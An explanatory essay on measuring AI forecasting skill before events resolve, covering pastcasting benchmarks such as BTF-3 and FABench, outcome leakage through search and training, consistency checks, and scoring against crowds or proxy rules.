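A developer can prepare for the slow case by keeping one older model in every round and deciding in advance how large a loss of accuracy would stop a release. A betting test could then continuously compare the new model with the older one. If accuracy had declined steeply, the developer would not have to wait for a fixed date to detect it, although the outcomes would arrive no sooner. Until those outcomes arrive, higher ratings are not evidence that the new model forecasts as well as the old one.

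## Evidence that does not wait for new events to resolve

Developers can compare models in three ways without waiting months for outcomes. They can test models on past events with the outcomes hidden, which is called pastcasting. They can also check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, or score forecasts against a later crowd forecast or market price. Each method can rank models wrongly, even with unlimited questions.

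### How pastcasting works

BTF-3 is the third edition of Bench to the Future, FutureSearch's pastcasting benchmark. The version FutureSearch describes has 1,907 resolved questions, of which 1,515 are yes-or-no and 392 are numeric. For each question, FutureSearch's software saved tens of thousands of web pages before the outcome was known. An AI agent gets the question and a simulated current date, searches the saved pages up to that date and submits a forecast. The outcome is already on record, so the forecast can be scored immediately.

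A full run takes hours and costs about $2,000, or roughly $1 per forecast. With the newest models at maximum effort, it costs more than $6,000. If σ is 0.10 and the questions are independent, 1,907 questions are enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.006. ForecastBench's main leaderboard takes about 20 weeks to detect a gap that small. The 1,907 questions also took months to resolve, but they resolved before the developer had a model to test.

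Developers can also rerun the same questions after changing one thing, which a live tournament doesn't allow. When FutureSearch moved GPT-5.5 from FutureSearch's research software to that of the model's developer, the score improved by 0.009 at about four times the cost. The same move made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces a similar benchmark called FABench. All 287 questions have a forecast date of 1 July 2026. One is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter, published on 13 August, would exceed 0.6%. Agents search an archive of 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all from before 1 July. They can also search the live web, where a separate language model checks each page for later information before the agent sees it.

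FutureSearch must plan each new question set in advance because it has to save pages while the questions are still open. Wang and colleagues can create questions for any past date their news archive covers. However, 287 questions are too few to separate similar models. The five best models had Brier scores between about 0.173 and 0.183, a range of about 0.010, but the smallest gap we can reliably detect with 287 questions is 0.015 if σ is 0.10.

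### Leaks through search

Many researchers have relied on search engines' date filters to hide outcomes, but these filters often fail. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with results limited to pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and for 55% when the search used DuckDuckGo.

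One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date, or listed events up to 2025 but not the event being forecast, which implied that it had not happened.

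El Lahib and colleagues then tested a language model on 93 questions for which a search had revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it. A normal search would return a mix of both, so the usual effect is probably smaller. But the difference of 0.134 is more than ten times the typical gap between two good models, so even occasional leaks could change a ranking.

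Saved pages prevent most of this, because a page saved before the event cannot report the outcome. But the order of the search results can still leak information. BTF-3's search tool runs a live Google search, removes every page without a saved copy and keeps the rest in Google's order, so pages that later events made important may rank too high. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. FABench avoids this problem by ranking its archived pages using only text from before the forecast date.

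Live web search is riskier even with a filter. FABench's reviewing model withheld 16% of the pages it checked. Wang and colleagues then had it recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning, and it found later information in 14 that had passed the first time. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that 1.37% of search results still leaked after filtering. Their agents could see up to 20 results per question. If leaks were spread at random, about a quarter of the questions with 20 results would have at least one leak, although not every leak reveals the answer.

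Leaks can't explain most of the benefit of search on FABench. Searching only the archive, which predates the forecast date, gave about four fifths of the full improvement. Adding or substituting web search improved scores by at most 1.5 Brier Index points over the archive alone, or about 0.012 in Brier score. Some of that gain may come from legitimate information that the archive lacked. But 0.012 is larger than the spread among the five best models, so archive-only scores are safer for ranking models.

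### Leaks through training

A model may also have learned the outcomes in training. An older website for human forecasters, described in *Introducing Pastcasting*, relied on users to skip questions whose answers they already knew, but this doesn't work for language models. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier studies found that telling a model to ignore events after a certain date does not reliably restore its earlier state of knowledge.

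The safest approach is to use only questions from after the model's training cut-off, but developers' stated cut-offs are not always reliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 denied knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it described the meeting and gave the correct date. They note that it could have guessed the date, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

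On BTF-3, this concern applies mainly to Claude Opus 5. Its stated cut-off is May 2026, and the questions have forecast dates in late April and May. FutureSearch (2026) tested it in several ways before publishing its score:

- It answered none of five questions about events in May 2026, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision.
- Its advantage over other models was no larger on questions that resolved close to its cut-off.
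- It gave fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models.
- In its largest wins, the important sources it cited were from before the forecast date.

The five recall questions are weak evidence on their own, because a model that knew 45% of such events would still have a 5% chance of failing all five. The other checks are more convincing. Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.011, a lead it could have gained by knowing the answers to about one question in twelve. But a model with that much knowledge would probably have made some near-certain forecasts that were right when every other model disagreed, and FutureSearch found none.

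Models with later cut-offs may still have an advantage even if no outcomes have leaked to them. The cut-offs of the models on BTF-3 range from June 2025 to May 2026, and a model that knows the news of spring 2026 can search more precisely. Newer models have the same advantage in live comparisons, and users benefit from it. The score is misleading only if someone interprets it as a measure of reasoning ability alone.

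### Old questions and long horizons

Pastcasting questions become unusable as developers release models with later cut-offs. The second edition, BTF-2, has 1,417 questions from October 2025. By April 2026 it was unsuitable for Claude Opus 4.7, whose cut-off was January 2026. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* that this model's forecasts appeared to use knowledge of later events.

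The need to avoid known outcomes also means that a pastcast horizon can't be longer than the time since the model's training cut-off. Testing ten-year forecasts, for example, would require a model whose training ended ten years ago. Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cut-off of June 2026 and came out in September, so pastcasting could initially test it only over two or three months. Testing its one-year forecasts would mean waiting until about July 2027. A live comparison that began at release would finish in September 2027, so pastcasting would save only about two months.

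A short window can also bias the choice of questions. FABench's longest horizon is 184 days, but every question had to resolve by 17 September, 78 days after the forecast date. Questions with later deadlines could be included only if they resolved early, usually because the event happened. Wang and colleagues give the example of whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September 2026. If it had not been released by mid-September, the question would still have been open and FABench would have had to leave it out. The same early-yes bias affects live leaderboards.

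Writing questions after the events can introduce other clues to the answers. Some of the agents that wrote FABench's questions searched the open web and could see the outcomes. News articles are also more likely to report things that happened than things that didn't. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one set created from news articles.

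### Tuning an agent to the test

Anyone who repeatedly tests changes on the same questions will eventually select some that scored better only by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes to an agent, none of which has a real effect. With 1,907 questions and a σ of 0.065, the best of the 20 will appear to improve the score by 0.002 to 0.003 on average. That is at least half the spread among the four agents ranked behind Claude Opus 5 on BTF-3's binary questions. Repeating the process can add further false gains.

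FutureSearch acknowledges this risk and treats live tournaments as the final test. Liptay and colleagues likewise warn that some of their best system's accuracy on BTF-2 may come from overfitting, or learning the quirks of a particular set of questions. Testing the finished agent on new questions would give a fairer score. FutureSearch has since expanded BTF-3 to 2,386 questions, so it could report scores on the newest questions separately for any agent tuned on the older ones.

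FutureSearch sells access to its forecasting system, which ranks first on BTF-3, so it has a commercial interest in the benchmark's reputation. Epoch AI, a research group, also publishes BTF-3 scores, but it copies them from FutureSearch's website, so they are not independent confirmation. FutureSearch has published the dataset, so others can check it.

### Whether pastcast rankings match live ones

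A pastcast score is useful for comparing models only if it ranks them in the same order as live forecasts would. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) presents results suggesting that pastcasting can be comparable to live forecasting. FutureSearch's later post makes the stronger claim that the two produce similar rankings, but it doesn't give a correlation or the number of models compared.

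Liptay and colleagues argue that BTF-2 supports the method because agents searching its saved pages were more accurate than earlier agents that had searched the live web. This is weak support, because leaks would also make pastcasting agents more accurate, and the later agents ran on newer models.

A more useful result in their paper comes from testing four models in two ways. In one test, the models read summaries of research from the live web in autumn 2025, when the outcomes were still unknown. In the other, the models did their own research on the saved pages.

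| Model | Brier score with live-web summaries | Brier score with own research on saved pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.153 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.163 | 0.165 |

If the saved pages often revealed outcomes, all four models should have scored much better with them. Three models' scores barely changed, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 0.022, which Liptay and colleagues attribute to the model finding information that the summaries lacked. This is good evidence against widespread leaks. But it doesn't show that pastcast and live rankings match, because both tests took place after the events, and the summaries removed the models' own research from the comparison.

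A direct test would run the same agents on the same questions twice, once before the outcomes and once afterwards with saved pages. It would also need more than a few agents, because with only four, two unrelated rankings would match exactly by chance 1 time in 24.

FutureSearch's own system has done well in live contests. It came second in Metaculus' main summer 2026 tournament and was 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench's main leaderboard. It also won three of 11 MiniBench contests from June to October 2026, and its lowest finish was 17th of 407. These results suggest that its skill is real, but they cover one system and don't show whether BTF-3 ranks other models correctly.

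*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, casts doubt on claims that AI has matched superforecasters if those claims rest only on resolved questions. In one study it discusses, a language model had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 questions, and the human crowd had 0.0952. Before a statistical adjustment to its forecasts, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Even if no information about the outcomes had leaked to the model, 177 questions would be too few to show which was better, because a lead of 0.0018 is less than half a standard error if σ is 0.065.

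Pastcasting is the best substitute for live results for choosing between versions of an agent, provided the questions come from after the training cut-off and the search tools return only saved pages. A surprising result about a new model still needs to be confirmed on live questions.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Researchers can check whether a model's forecasts contradict each other before the events resolve. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and if one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) develops tests of this kind, using questions that a language model writes from news articles.

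Contradictions have a guaranteed cost. Suppose a model gives a probability *a* to an event and *b* to the event not happening. Let *x* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *m* = (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2. The sum of the two Brier scores is

2(*m* − *x*)² + (*a* + *b* − 1)²/2.

The first term is the score for the consistent forecasts *m* and 1 − *m*. The second is a penalty that applies whatever the outcome. If a model answers 0.6 to both questions, the penalty is 0.02, or 0.01 per question. The model could avoid it by answering 0.5 to both.

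This evidence has no noise, but it rarely distinguishes good models from one another. If the two probabilities add up to 1.02 instead of 1.2, the penalty is only 0.0001 per question. FutureSearch found that leading agents rarely fail logical checks outright, so the checks identify only very bad forecasters.

FutureSearch therefore uses a broader measure. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts don't break any law of probability, but together they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is an 87.5% chance that it invades Austria, which is absurd.

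A language model reviews each agent's forecasts for such conflicts and revises the probabilities. It works through the questions in date order so that later questions cannot influence earlier revisions. The inconsistency score is the average change per question, in percentage points. Of the nine agents, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest score (0.96) and was the most accurate, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score (2.04) and was the least accurate.

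Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency measure showed significant differences within 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score. It required no outcomes, and it can in principle cover forecasts for the next 30 years as easily as forecasts for next month.

### What nine agents can show

A correlation of 0.85 among nine independent agents would be unlikely to arise by chance, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.97. The agents are not independent, though, because some run the same model in different software. There seem to be only six different models, and with six independent data points the interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.98.

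Much of the correlation also comes from the best and worst agents, which both measures rank first and last. Among the other seven, the rank correlation is about 0.68. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in ten. A new measure would be most useful for these seven, because the Brier score separates them least clearly.

The comparison of 26 pairs with 22 shows that the consistency measure is precise, but not that it measures forecasting skill. A count of the words in each agent's answers might separate all 36 pairs and still be unrelated to accuracy. Evidence of a link with accuracy has to come from the correlation, which rests on questions that resolve within weeks or months. FutureSearch calls consistency the best signal available for horizons of decades, but warns against trusting any single number that far ahead. It may be right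 about consistency, but nobody has tested the measure over decades.

### Consistent but wrong

A model that answers 0.5 to every question passes the check that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 1, but its forecasts are useless. In a more realistic failure, a model that wrongly forecasts a recession could give high probabilities to rising unemployment, falling share prices and lower interest rates, which are all consistent with one another.

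FutureSearch argues that such errors are unlikely in an otherwise reasonable agent, because many forecasts would have to be wrong in a coordinated way. That may be true of random mistakes, but a shared assumption can easily coordinate the errors. In the strategy-game study described earlier, the more capable models expected rapid growth to continue and missed the crash. A model could make that mistake consistently on every related question.

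Repeating a question doesn't reveal such errors either. Liptay and colleagues selected 200 questions that an earlier model had found difficult and ran a Claude Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of those forecasts may have been reasonable, since an event with a 20% chance sometimes happens. But agreement between runs did not guarantee that the forecasts were right, and Ma and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their repeated trials.

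The choice of reviewing model also matters because that model judges what is plausible. An agent that shares its mistaken assumptions will need fewer revisions. Using reviewers from several developers would reduce this bias, unless they all learned the same mistake from similar training data.

Developers could also train a model to look consistent, which might add little accuracy. FutureSearch's revisions improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, but the largest gain was 0.0031, for Claude Sonnet 5. On the current BTF-3 leaderboard, that model is 0.023 behind Claude Opus 5 on binary questions. Removing the contradictions would close only about an eighth of this gap, while making the weaker model look far more consistent. If developers start training for consistency, the correlation of 0.85 will no longer be a good guide to accuracy.

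### Scoring against a crowd

An outcome is either 0 or 1, so it is a noisy measure of a probability. A crowd forecast can be much closer to the true probability. In the earlier example, model A correctly forecasts 0.8 and model B forecasts 0.6. Model A's expected lead per question is 0.04 and the noise per question is 0.16, so reliably detecting its advantage from outcomes takes about 100 questions.

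Now suppose that the models are scored against a crowd forecast that is right on average but typically off by 0.10. The expected lead is still 0.04, but the noise falls to 2 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04, so about six questions are enough. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because a model's advantage varies from question to question and a crowd's errors on related questions are likely to be correlated.

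Besides reducing noise, this method lets evaluators score forecasts while the question is still open, and ForecastBench's 2024 design used it for this purpose. Evaluators could compare models after a week, even on questions about 2030.

### Why a crowd can't recognise a better forecaster

If the evaluator scores a model against the crowd's forecast from the day the model answered, the model must match that forecast exactly to get a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues point out that it can do this by looking up the market price. A model that forecasts more accurately than the crowd loses points each time it correctly disagrees.

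A later price can partly solve this problem, because it may reflect new information. Suppose the market price is 0.6 but the true probability is 0.8. Model A forecasts 0.8 and model B copies the price.

| Scored against | Model A's Brier score | Model B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Later price of 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Later price of 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Later price of 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Outcome, on average | 0.16 | 0.20 |

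Model A gets credit only if the price moves more than halfway towards its forecast. If traders learn the truth only when the event happens, model A will trail until then. Asking more questions would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

This mattered less when language models were much worse than the crowd. In FABench's comparison with Polymarket, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 Brier Index points below the market and 2.7 above it. The comparison's 54 questions were too few to show that any of the six was better or worse than the market. But when models score this close to the market, an evaluator can no longer assume that the model is wrong when its forecast differs from the market price.

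Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the market price and measuring how much they improve on it. This rewards knowledge that the crowd lacks, but the evaluator again has to wait for actual outcomes.

### Proxy scoring rules

Proxy scoring rules are meant to reward honest forecasts when no outcome is available. They apply an ordinary rule, such as the Brier score, using an estimate built from other people's forecasts in place of the outcome. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that such a score reflects accuracy if the estimate is unbiased. The method's developers recommend averaging the forecasts and then moving the average away from 50%, because averages tend to be too cautious when each forecaster may have only part of the evidence.

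Honest reporting is also harder to guarantee than when forecasts are scored against real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the rule can reward honest reports if all forecasters consider the combined estimate better than their own. A forecaster who believes 0.8 but expects the combined estimate to be 0.6 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.6. A model trained with this score would learn to predict the combined estimate instead of the event.

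Surrogate scoring rules are designed to correct for the crowd's mistakes. They use the forecasts to make a yes-or-no guess at the outcome, estimate how often such guesses are wrong, and adjust the scores for that error rate. Suppose the guess is wrong 10% of the time, whichever way the question resolves. A forecast of 0.8 then gets a score of −0.035 if the guess is yes and 0.715 if it is no. If the event happens, the average score is 0.9 × (−0.035) + 0.1 × 0.715 = 0.04, which is the Brier score the forecast would get against the actual outcome.

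This method avoids the wait for outcomes, but its scores are still noisy. In the example with models A and B, detecting A's advantage would take about 190 questions, compared with about 100 using real outcomes. The correction also requires errors in the guess to be independent of the model's forecast. If the model copies the crowd, both tend to be wrong on the same questions, and the model's score will look better than it should.
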